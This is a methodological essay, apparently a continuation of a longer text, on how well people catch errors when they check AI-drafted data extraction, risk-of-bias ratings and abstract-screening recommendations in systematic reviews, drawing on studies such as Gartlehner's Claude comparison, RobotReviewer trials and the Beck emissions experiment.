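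The pairs may have settled disagreements badly. To get from 4% to 15%, they would have had to choose the wrong answer in about a third of their disagreements. The two people may also have made many of the same errors. For example, if everyone got the same 15 entries in every 100 wrong and each person made another 5 errors at random, each form would contain 20 errors. Comparing the forms would reveal nearly all the random errors, leaving about 15. The published totals are consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

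Shared errors are plausible because trial reports are often unclear. Mathes and colleagues point to poor reporting, such as a paper that doesn't identify its primary outcome, and to statistical methods that reviewers may not know. They also describe a study by Tendal and colleagues in which reviewers extracted the same trials and calculated each treatment's effect in standard deviations. The reviewers' results agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations for only about half of the trials. Such disagreements are useful because they show that a paper can be read in more than one way.

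But sometimes both people make the same mistake. Suppose a review needs each trial's result at the end of treatment, and a paper reports results at 8 and 12 weeks. The abstract emphasises week 12, but treatment stopped at week 8, according to the methods section. Two careful people could both enter the 12-week result, and their forms would agree. Their forms would also agree if both overlooked an outcome and left its row blank. In the answers that E and colleagues scored, omissions were more common than incorrect entries among the outcome data (45% against 5%).

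Tang and colleagues suggest using three extractors. A third person would help catch slips and could break a tie when the first two disagree, but might well misread the 8-week trial in the same way. An instruction in the extraction form to look up when treatment ended would probably help more with that error. Mathes and colleagues would reserve independent extraction for the data that decide a review's conclusions, such as its primary outcomes, and accept a less rigorous method for the rest. This fits the evidence reasonably well, as long as nobody treats two matching forms as proof that an entry is right.

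## Checking extraction forms filled in by AI

People who verify a colleague's extraction seem to remove less than half of its errors. To test whether they do better or worse with an AI's draft, researchers must know which of its entries are wrong. The closest experiment to such a test used company reports instead of clinical trials. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper in April 2026.

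### Checking emissions figures

Each participant saw ten tables, one per screen. Each table came with a value, attributed to the AI, for the company's emissions in a certain year and "scope", and the participant marked the value as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions.) The researchers had written the values themselves, planting errors like those LLMs had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right answers.

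Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Half had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the rest only had to mark it. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned, by finishing among the most accurate tenth.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of their seven values were wrong. The paper measures undercorrection, the share of wrong values that a person accepts, which is 1 minus the catch rate. It also measures overcorrection, the share of correct values that a person marks as incorrect. Overcorrection is close to a false correction, although half of the participants did not have to enter a replacement.

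How often people caught an error depended mostly on its kind. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers, such as one with two digits confused, and about 77% of values from a different year or scope. They caught only 31% of values that broke a rule printed on the screen, where they had to understand the rule to spot the error. Only 21% of participants correctly judged one further table, where the AI's value was correct but recognising this required knowing that companies can count emissions from bought electricity in two ways.

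If the four wrong tables contained one error of each type, as seems likely, participants caught about 67% of the errors on average. By the same reasoning, they marked about a third of the correct values as incorrect, mostly because of that one confusing table. Their overall accuracy was also about 67%, compared with the 57% they would have scored by marking every value as incorrect.

People spent about as long on screens with a wrong value (54 seconds on average) as on screens with a correct one (55 seconds).

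### What made people accept wrong values

Participants who had to type in the right value rejected fewer values overall. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%). In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but these participants still rejected fewer values.

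The abstract describes this as reduced engagement, which seems too strong. If people miss more errors and their accuracy still rises, they must be objecting to fewer correct values. With four wrong values and three correct ones, a two-point rise in accuracy means that this overcorrection fell by about 5 points or more. This looks like a higher criterion, meaning that people needed more suspicion before they objected. Some of the change may have been useful, because a person who has to supply the right value must look for it, and may discover that the AI had it right.

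Still, the finding matters for extraction forms because everyone who checks one is in the more demanding condition. Accepting an entry may take one click, whereas correcting it means finding and typing another value. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group mark errors and another correct them, so that marking an error takes no more effort than accepting the entry.

Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three values made a meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best. The results by error type favour the second explanation, since a bonus doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the rule. The result for the first three values is weak evidence against complacency, which should develop over a long run of correct answers, because three is a very short run and most of the values that followed were wrong.

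Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong values than the other half. They also objected to more correct values but were still more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

This result doesn't yet justify staffing a review with sceptics. People's attitudes weren't assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that the regression didn't cover. Sceptics also had an advantage because four in every seven values were wrong. Being quick to object would help much less with a draft that has few errors.

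### How far crowd workers stand for reviewers

The participants were US crowd workers recruited through Prolific. Their task resembled extraction in that they had to find the right cell in a table and decide whether its value met a written definition, much as a reviewer decides whether 212 is the number randomised or the number analysed.

Reviewers know more about their subject than the crowd workers did, so they should catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on a definition. But the crowd workers' task was easier in other ways. The table was already on the screen, so they didn't have to find it in a PDF. Checking the ten values took about nine minutes, so none of them had already worked through dozens of forms. And because so many values were wrong, they had good reason to stay suspicious. Reviewers' catch rates could therefore be higher or lower than these. The order of difficulty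 seems more likely to hold for reviewers, since a checker will usually notice a garbled number more easily than a real number that answers a slightly different question.

The experiment also had no group that extracted values without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues regret. Someone who doesn't understand the Scope 2 rules would probably make mistakes on a blank form too.

Lay checkers can still be useful. Beck's (2025) dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, describes a related project in which non-experts judged emissions values that real LLMs had extracted. Combining LLMs and non-experts substantially reduced the need for experts, presumably because many entries were easy to settle.

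### AI-assisted extraction in six working reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested AI drafts checked by people under ordinary working conditions. They compared two ways of extracting data in six systematic reviews already under way, on topics from bereavement care to hospital infections. The reviews supplied 63 studies with 9,341 data items.

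*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes two teams that extracted data from the same studies. In the human-only team, one person extracted the data and another checked them. In the AI-assisted team, someone wrote prompts for Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, which extracted the data, and a person then checked them. Since both teams checked their data, the main difference was whether a person or Claude had written the draft. Adjudicators who didn't know which form came from which team compared the two and consulted the article wherever the forms differed.

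Later slides with the same title by Gartlehner (2025) add the types of error and the median times.

| | AI draft, checked by a person | Human draft, checked by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

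The two-point advantage in accuracy is larger than expected by chance, according to the published confidence intervals. But those intervals would be too narrow if they treat the 9,341 items as separate observations, because items extracted from the same study by the same person tend to be right or wrong together. One review contributed 35% of the items. Accuracy also varied far more by topic than by method. In the implementation review, one of the two that finished first, 5.5% of AI-assisted items and 6.5% of human-only items were wrong. In the bereavement review, the figures were 13.6% and 15.4%.

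The two methods did not clearly differ in major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected. The finished forms contained an average of about four major errors per study with either method. How alarming that is depends on how the adjudicators distinguished major from minor errors, which Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge required subjective judgement.

The time saved per study, a median of 41 minutes, also varied a lot. In the tobacco review, AI assistance cut the median time from 113 minutes to 45. In the review of nerve blocks, it raised the median from 60 minutes to 85. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concludes that an LLM can improve accuracy. The journal version more cautiously describes AI assistance as a possible, more efficient alternative, which fits the results better.

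The paper also gives a positive predictive value of 99.2% for the AI-assisted forms. This can't be the share of filled-in entries that were right, because data in the wrong place alone made up 1.8% of the items. The calculation probably counts an entry as a false positive only if the article contained no data for it, and treats a wrong number as a failure to find the right one.

Both accuracy figures may be too high. The adjudicators went back to the article only when the forms differed, so if both teams made the same error, it counted as correct.

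### How many of Claude's errors the checkers caught

The published abstract and Gartlehner's slides give error rates for the finished forms but not for Claude's drafts, so the checkers' catch rate can't be calculated. Under the residual-error formula, and assuming no false corrections, a final error rate of 9% could result from very different catch rates. The checkers would have removed 10% of the errors if 10% of Claude's entries were wrong, 36% if 14% were wrong (the median in published tests of AI extraction), and 71% if 31% were wrong (the highest rate in those tests).

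According to Gartlehner's 2024 slides, Claude extracted 160 items from ten trials in an earlier test without any human check and got 96.3% of them right. We can't assume the same accuracy before checking in the six reviews, because the checkers would then have started with 3.7% errors and ended with 9%, which is hard to believe. The earlier task was probably easier. It involved 16 items per trial, all from well-reported drug trials, and data scientists had helped with the prompts.

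When the researchers reran the prompts from that test four weeks later, Claude made about as many errors, but with one exception they were in different items. If this is typical, a checker can't rely on learning which fields to distrust. However, each run contained only five or six errors.

### How poor checking and better forms can go together

Beck's participants missed about a third of the planted errors, yet Gartlehner's AI-assisted team produced slightly better forms than people working without AI. Both results can be true because the accuracy of a finished form depends on how accurate the AI's draft was as well as how well people checked it.

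The table below shows two invented ways of arriving at Gartlehner's results for 1,000 entries, ignoring false corrections.

| | Errors in draft | Share caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human draft | 200 | 45% | 110 |
| AI draft, weaker check | 140 | 36% | 90 |
| AI draft, stronger check | 200 | 55% | 90 |

The published accuracy would be 91% with either the weaker or the stronger check. With the weaker check, people are worse at catching Claude's errors than at catching a colleague's, as automation bias would predict, and the AI-assisted form is better only because Claude's draft was better. With the stronger check, Claude's draft is no better than a person's, and the improvement comes from the checker.

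A team that only wants to choose between these methods for a similar review doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The explanation matters when the draft changes. Suppose the team starts a review on a harder topic and the software gets 250 of 1,000 entries wrong. The weaker check would leave 160 errors and the stronger one about 112, and the team could not predict which to expect from a record of 91% accuracy on earlier reviews.

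The two studies also tested different people on different mixes of errors. Beck and colleagues deliberately included rule-based errors that few people caught. The reviewers could have done much better than the crowd workers if most of the errors in Claude's drafts were garbled or obviously misplaced numbers, but they might have done no better if most were plausible numbers for the wrong quantity.

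### LEADS and TrialMind

Two pilot studies give a rough idea of how often people catch the AI's errors, because the researchers also tested the software alone. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, developed LEADS, an LLM trained on published reviews and trial records. In their extraction study, two medical researchers each completed 360 tasks drawn from 90 trial publications, doing half the tasks unaided and half with LEADS's answers in view.

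With LEADS, the two researchers got 85% right, compared with 80% unaided, and their average time per task fell from 114 seconds to 83. Annotators separately checked a sample of LEADS's own output by hand and found that 66.2% of study characteristics and 56.7% of trial results were correct. If the drafts in the user study were about this accurate, the researchers removed between 56% and 65% of the errors.

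That catch rate would be better than the estimates for people checking each other's work. But it is based on the assumption that the hand-checked sample was as difficult as the user study, and the 85% is an average over four kinds of task, some of which may have had better drafts. Checkers also have no reason to relax when a third or more of a draft's entries are wrong. And with two participants, the result depends heavily on who they were.

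TrialMind, an earlier system from the same research group, uses general-purpose LLMs such as GPT-4. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, again with two participants. Each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected TrialMind's drafts for another five. Accuracy was 23.5% higher with the drafts, and the work took 63.4% less time. The accuracy gain is probably relative, since the group describes LEADS's improvement from 0.80 to 0.85 as about 6%. With so few studies, one unusually difficult paper in the by-hand set could account for much of the accuracy gain.

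In reviews of immunotherapy, TrialMind without a human check got 95% of the entries on study design right and 74% of those on the participants, but only 42% of the results. A checker's time would therefore be best spent on the results, which need the most correction and go into the meta-analysis. A checker who gives every field the same attention spends much of it on entries that are nearly always right. The TrialMind paper describes invented data as manageable because experts can correct them when they look at the source. That is plausible, but the published account of the user study doesn't report how often the participants did so.

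Other studies measure the accuracy of the AI's draft more thoroughly than how well people check it, so their figures suggest how many errors a checker will face but not how many the checker will find. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) compared unchecked output from ChatGPT and Elicit, a research assistant built on LLMs, with data that two people had extracted. Both tools found roughly 90% of the data. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, a customised ChatGPT agreed with human extraction on 91% of the data in one review and 89% in another. Extraction with this tool took under 14 minutes per study including human review, 22 minutes less than by hand.

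### Anchoring on a pre-filled value

None of these studies directly measured whether a pre-filled value pulls the checker's own answer towards it. Researchers could test this by showing different checkers different wrong values for the same entry. Suppose a graph shows a mean of 7.5, but half of the checkers see 6.2 on the form and the others see 8.8. Without anchoring, both groups should give about the same average answer. If the averages are 7.0 and 8.0, a difference of 2.6 in the pre-filled values has produced a difference of 1.0 in the answers, or about 38% as much.

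Gartlehner's comparison contains an indirect sign that the values Claude entered influenced the finished forms. Fabricated data were the only type of error more common with AI assistance (0.8% against 0.5%, a difference of about 28 items). LLMs are known for inventing data, so Claude probably produced many of these entries and the checkers missed them. The checkers may have anchored on Claude's values, but the result would have been the same if they had never opened the article.

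Beck and colleagues cite an older study by Fort and Sagot, in which people labelled words by part of speech. People who started from a machine's labels made more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people who started from scratch. If extraction works the same way, one method could distort a meta-analysis more than another with the same error rate. Random errors across trials partly cancel out, whereas software that regularly enters the number analysed instead of the number randomised shifts the data from many trials in the same direction.

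An AI draft can also influence which parts of a paper people read. Participants in the LEADS study said that the AI's answers helped them find the relevant passage quickly, whereas without AI they spent much of their time reading the whole paper. This probably explains most of the time saved, but it also means that an answer based on the wrong passage could lead the checker to that passage too.

TrialMind's errors suggest that this happens often. Of the 76 errors in extracted results that Wang and colleagues classified, 36 were inaccurate extractions and only 3 were invented data. The inaccurate extractions often arose because a paper described the same thing in several places. For example, a report may give the total number of patients who received a treatment, then the outcomes for only those with lung cancer. If the review is about lung cancer and the form contains the total, a checker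 who searches the paper for that number will find it, even though it is the wrong one. Beck's participants caught about 77% of values from the wrong year or scope, but the right value was in the same small table as the wrong one.

### Drafts from newer models

The six reviews used versions of Claude from 2023 and 2024, and TrialMind and LEADS also rely on models from that period, which are old by the standards of the field. Newer models may make fewer errors, but we can't tell from Gartlehner's results whether people would check the newer models' drafts as carefully.

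Most tests of newer models have not included a human checker. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, for instance, compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro with a reference standard on eight studies. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* also points out that most evaluations used only a single model, a small dataset or a single run, and that in several, researchers had LLMs grade their own output.

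*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol from June, describes a closer successor to Gartlehner's study. It will compare two teams on 100 randomised trials in children, with 44 independent items per trial. In one team, one person will extract the data and another will check them. In the other, a person will check a draft by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model released in February 2026. The researchers will also keep Claude's unchecked output to test whether Claude can find its own errors.

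The researchers could calculate a catch rate from those unchecked drafts, but only if they compare the drafts with the correct answers for every item. The protocol provides for a reference standard only where the two teams' finished forms disagree. The forms will usually agree when a checker has fixed one of Claude's errors and disagree when the checker has missed it, so the count would include most of the missed errors but few of the fixed ones.

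Suppose Claude makes 100 errors, the checker fixes 60, and the human-only team gets 90% of the same items right. The checker and the human-only team would then agree on about 54 of the 60 fixed items and disagree on about 6. They would also disagree on at least 36 of the 40 items with missed errors. A catch rate calculated from the disagreements alone would be 14% or less, although the checker caught 60% of the errors.

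## Checking risk-of-bias judgements suggested by software

A checker can look up a trial's sample size in the paper, but has to judge its risk of bias. The original version of Cochrane's tool splits this judgement into domains. One covers whether the investigators assigned people to groups at random. Another, allocation concealment, covers whether the staff enrolling people could have known which group came next. Two more cover blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. One of these is for participants and staff, and the other is for the people measuring the outcome. The reviewer rates each domain as low, high or unclear risk and usually copies a sentence from the paper to support the rating.

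Competent reviewers often disagree about these ratings. Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace (2015), in *RobotReviewer*, compared ratings of trials that appear in more than one Cochrane review. In the four domains above, the second review's rating matched the first in 78% to 85% of cases, even with high and unclear risk combined. So some apparent errors in a suggested rating are differences of opinion.

### How RobotReviewer fills in a judgement

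RobotReviewer is older than the LLM tools. Marshall and colleagues trained it to associate words in a trial report with risk-of-bias ratings, using 12,808 reports that Cochrane reviewers had already rated. Where a reviewer had quoted the report, a program found the quoted sentence and labelled it as an example of relevant text.

RobotReviewer picks out the sentences in a new report that are most likely to matter for a domain, then gives their words extra weight when it predicts the rating. For example, the word "computer" suggests a low risk of bias in a sentence about randomisation but means little elsewhere. RobotReviewer rates the risk as either low or high/unclear. Its web interface shows the paper on the left, with the supporting sentences highlighted, and the suggested ratings on the right. The reviewer can change the highlighting or the ratings.

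### The randomised user study

For *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) recruited 41 volunteers, two thirds of whom had completed at least five systematic reviews. Each volunteer assessed four articles from a pool of 52. RobotReviewer had filled in the form for two of the four, chosen at random, and the other two forms were blank.

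The volunteers took an average of 755 seconds per article with suggestions and 824 without, a saving of 8%. In a model that adjusted for each person's speed and compared times as ratios, the saving was 25% (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%). The figures probably differ because a few very long sessions distort a plain average. With suggestions, the standard deviation was 868 seconds, larger than the average.

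The volunteers left 301 of the 328 suggested judgements unchanged (about 92%, though the paper gives 91%). They left 62% of the highlights unchanged, partly edited 35% and replaced 4%.

Some of the researchers' colleagues had worried that people would approve the suggestions without reading the article, and a few volunteers raised the same concern. Soboczenski et al. reply that people who did this would have saved far more than 25% of their time. The volunteers still spent over 12 minutes on each assisted article and edited more than a third of the highlights.

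The argument based on time is weak. The volunteers worked online and unsupervised, so the recorded times may include interruptions, and they varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to a typical session. People can also spend time on an entry without noticing what is wrong with it, as often happened when crowd workers checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues.

The edits are better evidence, but they mainly show that the volunteers read the highlighted sentences. They changed the highlights for 126 judgements and the judgement itself for only 27, and someone can delete an irrelevant sentence without asking whether the judgement is right. The volunteers also added about a tenth of the text in the final highlights, so they read at least a little beyond what RobotReviewer had marked. They probably weren't approving suggestions blindly, but the edits don't show how many wrong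 ones they caught.

### What 91% acceptance can mean

Soboczenski and colleagues did not compare the final judgements with a reference standard, so nobody knows which of the 27 changes were improvements. Still, the number of changes sets a limit. With only two possible ratings, changing a wrong one always corrects it and changing a right one always spoils it. The volunteers therefore corrected at most 27 errors, and

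highest possible catch rate = 27 ÷ (328 × share of suggestions that were wrong)

| Suggestions that were right | Wrong suggestions among 328 | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 89 | 30% |
| 80% | 66 | 41% |
| 92% | 26 | 100% |

The lowest possible catch rate is zero in every row, because all 27 changes could have been false corrections.

The applicable row depends on RobotReviewer's accuracy. In the 2015 evaluation, its ratings matched those of a Cochrane review in about 73% of cases on average, ranging from 67% to 76% by domain. If these figures are taken at face value, the volunteers caught no more than 30% of the errors.

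But the Cochrane ratings contain errors too. If each reviewer is right with probability *p* and reviewers' errors are independent, two reviewers agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The average agreement between Cochrane reviews in these domains was about 82%, which gives *p* = 90%. If RobotReviewer is right with probability *q*, it matches a reviewer with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For that to equal 73%, *q* must be about 79%, close to the middle row of the table.

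The volunteers also used a later version, which combined the original method with a neural network. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022) report in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* that, during development, RobotReviewer scored 1 or 2 percentage points higher than new human assessors when its developers compared both with the original ratings. By the same arithmetic, about 92% of its suggestions would then be right, and the volunteers could have caught every error. Yet Soboczenski and colleagues, who include RobotReviewer's developers, say it is still less accurate than people. The acceptance rate could therefore reflect either very poor or excellent checking.

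A more informative measure would be how often people agree with suggestions they haven't seen. The study had unaided judgements for the blank-form articles and could have compared them with RobotReviewer ratings that the reviewers never saw. If unaided reviewers matched these hidden suggestions 80% of the time and people who saw the suggestions accepted 92%, the 12-point gap would measure how much the suggestions changed people's judgements, whether towards right answers or wrong ones.

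The existing figures are weak evidence of such a gap. The volunteers agreed with RobotReviewer about 92% of the time, while separate Cochrane reviews agree with each other about 82% of the time. An unaided reviewer who is right 90% of the time would match even flawless software on only 90% of judgements. But the articles may have been unusually easy, or the highlights may have led people to better judgements than they would have reached alone, so the figures don't prove automation bias.

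### RobotReviewer in working reviews

Arno, Elliott and colleagues, in *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*, planned a test of RobotReviewer in reviews that teams were already doing. *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports the results. For each study, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form filled in by RobotReviewer, and the other received a blank one. Fifteen teams joined, and the seven that finished assessed 145 studies.

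Reviewers given RobotReviewer's suggestions made accurate assessments 88.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for reviewers without them. This was a noninferiority trial, which tests only whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. RobotReviewer met that standard, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.3 percentage points worse to 6.5 points better. At the worse end, assisted reviewers would get about 19% of assessments wrong instead of 10%. It also remains unclear whether the suggestions saved time, because the estimated saving was 1.4 minutes per assessment, with an interval from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

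As in Gartlehner's comparison of extraction methods, similar final accuracy doesn't show how many of the software's errors people caught. The standard used to measure accuracy may also be a problem. Review teams normally settle their ratings by consensus, and if "accurate" meant agreeing with that consensus, the assisted reviewer had helped to set the standard. Any wrong suggestion that both reviewers accepted would then count as correct.

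Jardim and colleagues ran a smaller study at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, within two reviews. One covered rehabilitation for people on long-term sick leave, and the other covered treatment for people who commit sexual violence in close relationships. The researchers had hoped to include a group without RobotReviewer's suggestions, but neither project leader wanted one, so all six reviewers used the software, on one of two platforms, for 26 trials. The larger review supplied 23 of the trials, and the researchers told its reviewers to read the suggestions.

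The reviewers' own ratings agreed with RobotReviewer's in 133 of 160 cases (83%). When pairs of reviewers agreed on a final rating, it matched a reviewer's original one in 130 of 160 cases (81%). Jardim and colleagues conclude that RobotReviewer was as accurate as any one reviewer. But the 83% measures how often reviewers accepted RobotReviewer's suggestions, and people who had seen those suggestions also decided the final ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison also favoured the software because RobotReviewer chose between two ratings and people chose between three, so there were more ways for a person's rating to be overruled.

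The distribution of corrections across domains is better evidence that the reviewers were really checking. Thirteen of the 27 corrections to RobotReviewer concerned the blinding of outcome assessors, the domain in which it had also done worst in the 2015 evaluation. People who changed ratings at random would have spread their corrections more evenly. Experience made no detectable difference to how many corrections a reviewer made, but six people are too few to show that it doesn't matter.

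Experience did affect what the reviewers thought of the software. The newer ones liked the highlighted text because it showed them where to look, and said that disagreeing with RobotReviewer made them discuss the ratings more thoroughly. The experienced ones found much of the text distracting. One reviewer said of RobotReviewer, "When it was wrong, it was really off", and several agreed. But the reviewers rejected most of a colleague's ratings for several trials, and never rejected most of RobotReviewer's for any trial. Even after seeing the results, they wanted to keep two human reviewers and add the software, because they valued the discussion. They may have held back criticism, since the researchers who asked for their views were colleagues responsible for promoting machine learning at the institute.

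### Suggestions from language models

Most recent studies test the language model without a person checking its ratings. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings of 50 trials with human ratings, and *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models. The measured accuracy depends on whose ratings count as correct. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's ratings were 65% accurate when compared with those in Cochrane reviews and 74% accurate when compared with those of the study's own reviewers.

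Newer models can still make many judgements that a checker needs to correct. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini matched the agreed human rating in 64.5% of cases, even though people had already found the relevant passages for it. Individual human reviewers matched the agreed rating in 87.5% to 91.4% of cases.

In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two experts checked answers that GPT-3.5 had drafted to the questions in RoB 2, the second version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, for 276 trials in children. RoB 2 asks up to 22 questions about a trial and uses a flowchart to convert the answers into ratings. The experts kept only 57.6% of the drafted answers, far less than the 92% of judgements that the RobotReviewer volunteers kept.

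The experts were not necessarily more vigilant. They chose among five answers, including "probably yes" and "probably no", so they had more opportunities to make a small change. GPT-3.5 was also a poor assessor. Its unedited answers would have rated 101 of the trials as high risk, compared with 47 after the experts' changes. The experts often overruled it, but Chintalapati and colleagues did not measure how much its suggestions influenced the experts' decisions to keep the other answers.

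Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, come closest to measuring a catch rate. Two experienced reviewers first established the right ratings for 161 judgements from 24 trials. Two clinicians who hadn't seen those ratings then selected passages from each trial report, and a model called TRoB-1 used the passages to suggest ratings, each with a supporting quotation and a short explanation. The clinicians could change any part of a suggestion. Because they chose different passages, they received slightly different suggestions.

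| | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 42 | 43 |
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 13 (31%) | 18 (42%) |
| Right suggestions spoiled | 0 | 0 |
| Judgements right after the check | 82.0% | 84.5% |

The first clinician changed at least 13 of the 161 ratings, and so left at most 92% unchanged. The acceptance rate in the RobotReviewer study was about the same, but here the clinician corrected fewer than a third of the errors. Li and colleagues stress that the check introduced no new errors. This is a real strength, but it is also consistent with a checker who is reluctant to change ratings.

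The first clinician spent five and a half hours selecting passages, then 52 minutes checking the output, or about 20 seconds per judgement. The clinicians had therefore read the relevant text before they saw the suggestions, yet they still accepted most of the wrong ones. Some of those errors may have been impossible to spot from the trial report, because the reviewers who set the standard could also consult protocols and trial registries. Li and colleagues had no group of clinicians working without suggestions, so the clinicians might have made many of the same mistakes unaided.

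The clinicians corrected TRoB-1's wrong suggestions more often when the correct rating was high risk. TRoB-1 had given a milder rating to 12 of these judgements in the first clinician's set and 11 in the second's, and the clinicians corrected 5 and 7 of them. They corrected only 27% and 34% of the other wrong suggestions. Both clinicians rated some judgements as low risk when the correct rating was unclear, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. To catch that mistake, a checker has to notice that the trial report leaves something out. TRoB-1 chooses a rating and then gives reasons for it, and Li and colleagues accept that reading those reasons may have swayed the clinicians.

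## Screening abstracts with an AI recommendation in view

A person screening studies for a review decides thousands of times whether to keep or drop a record. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data in which the median review had 2,928 titles and abstracts to screen. About 8% of these went on to full-text reading, and 1% ended up in the review. A screener who doubts an AI recommendation often has only the abstract, which may not contain the answer, whereas someone who doubts a sample size on an extraction form can check it in the paper.

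### How the recommendation reaches the screener

Kataoka and colleagues describe a free browser extension in which an LLM reads each title and abstract, estimates the probability that the record belongs in the review, and gives reasons and supporting passages. The team sets a cut-off, and the software labels every record below it as excluded. When people then screen by hand, they see the probability and the highlighted passages beside the abstract before they have formed their own opinion.

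The extension has a "Blind" switch to keep reviewers independent, but during abstract screening it hides only human colleagues' decisions and leaves the LLM's visible. Two people can therefore screen "blind" after reading the same probability from the LLM, much as two extractors in Covidence can start from the same suggestion. At the full-text stage, the software hides the LLM's decision by default.

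Other software ranks the records instead of labelling them. In active learning, a person labels a few records, then the software predicts which of the rest are relevant and shows the most likely ones first, updating the order after every decision. A record's position therefore reveals the prediction, so someone who has reached the three-thousandth record knows that the software rated it unlikely to be relevant. Some teams stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. Under that rule, a screener who wrongly excludes a late record loses that study and also makes the team stop sooner.

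A recommendation can also determine how much a person reads. In *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, a review of research on why clinical trials fail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted abstracts into five levels of relevance. A person read the full abstract at levels 4 and 5 but only the title at levels 2 and 3. A screener who knows this procedure can infer the model's rating from how much text is shown, and has less text to use in judging whether a low rating is wrong.

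People see less of the AI's recommendations when they are sent only the records on which models disagree. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching, two LLMs screened records separately and a person reviewed those on which they disagreed. That person could know that the models had disagreed without knowing which one favoured inclusion. But the person would not see records that both models got wrong, and the paper warns that models may fail in correlated ways.

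### What approval and disapproval do to screeners

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (PsyArXiv preprint, January 2026) tests how seeing an opinion affects people who screen abstracts. Its preregistered experiments had 977 participants from three groups: Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups, which saw AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI opinion. Every participant judged some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one, and some with no journal named.

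The AI's recommendation strongly and consistently influenced inclusion decisions in all three groups. Journal prestige had little influence, mainly making people more likely to include an irrelevant abstract when it carried the name of a prestigious journal.

If, as the design implies, people in the recommendation group saw the AI approve relevant and irrelevant abstracts alike, its opinion gave them no information about which ones to keep. It could shift their criterion, making them more or less willing to include an abstract, but it couldn't help them tell relevant abstracts from irrelevant ones. Approval leads people to include more abstracts of both kinds, and disapproval leads them to exclude more of both.

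These results are easier to interpret than those of the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, which had no group working without AI. Who saw which opinion was random, so the differences between groups reflect the opinion's influence rather than the difficulty of the abstracts. The differences show how susceptible screeners are, but not how much harm a real tool would do. A real tool is right far more often than one that approves of everything, so following it would often improve a screener's decisions.

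People also have good reason to give an AI appraisal more weight than a journal's name, so the appraisal's stronger effect is not in itself a sign of poor judgement. The appraisal is about whether the abstract fits the review, whereas a prestigious journal publishes both relevant and irrelevant studies.

The similar pattern in students and professionals suggests that general work experience doesn't remove the effect. The size of the effect may still vary from person to person, and people who have screened for twenty reviews may react differently. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced readers followed many of the wrong suggestions.

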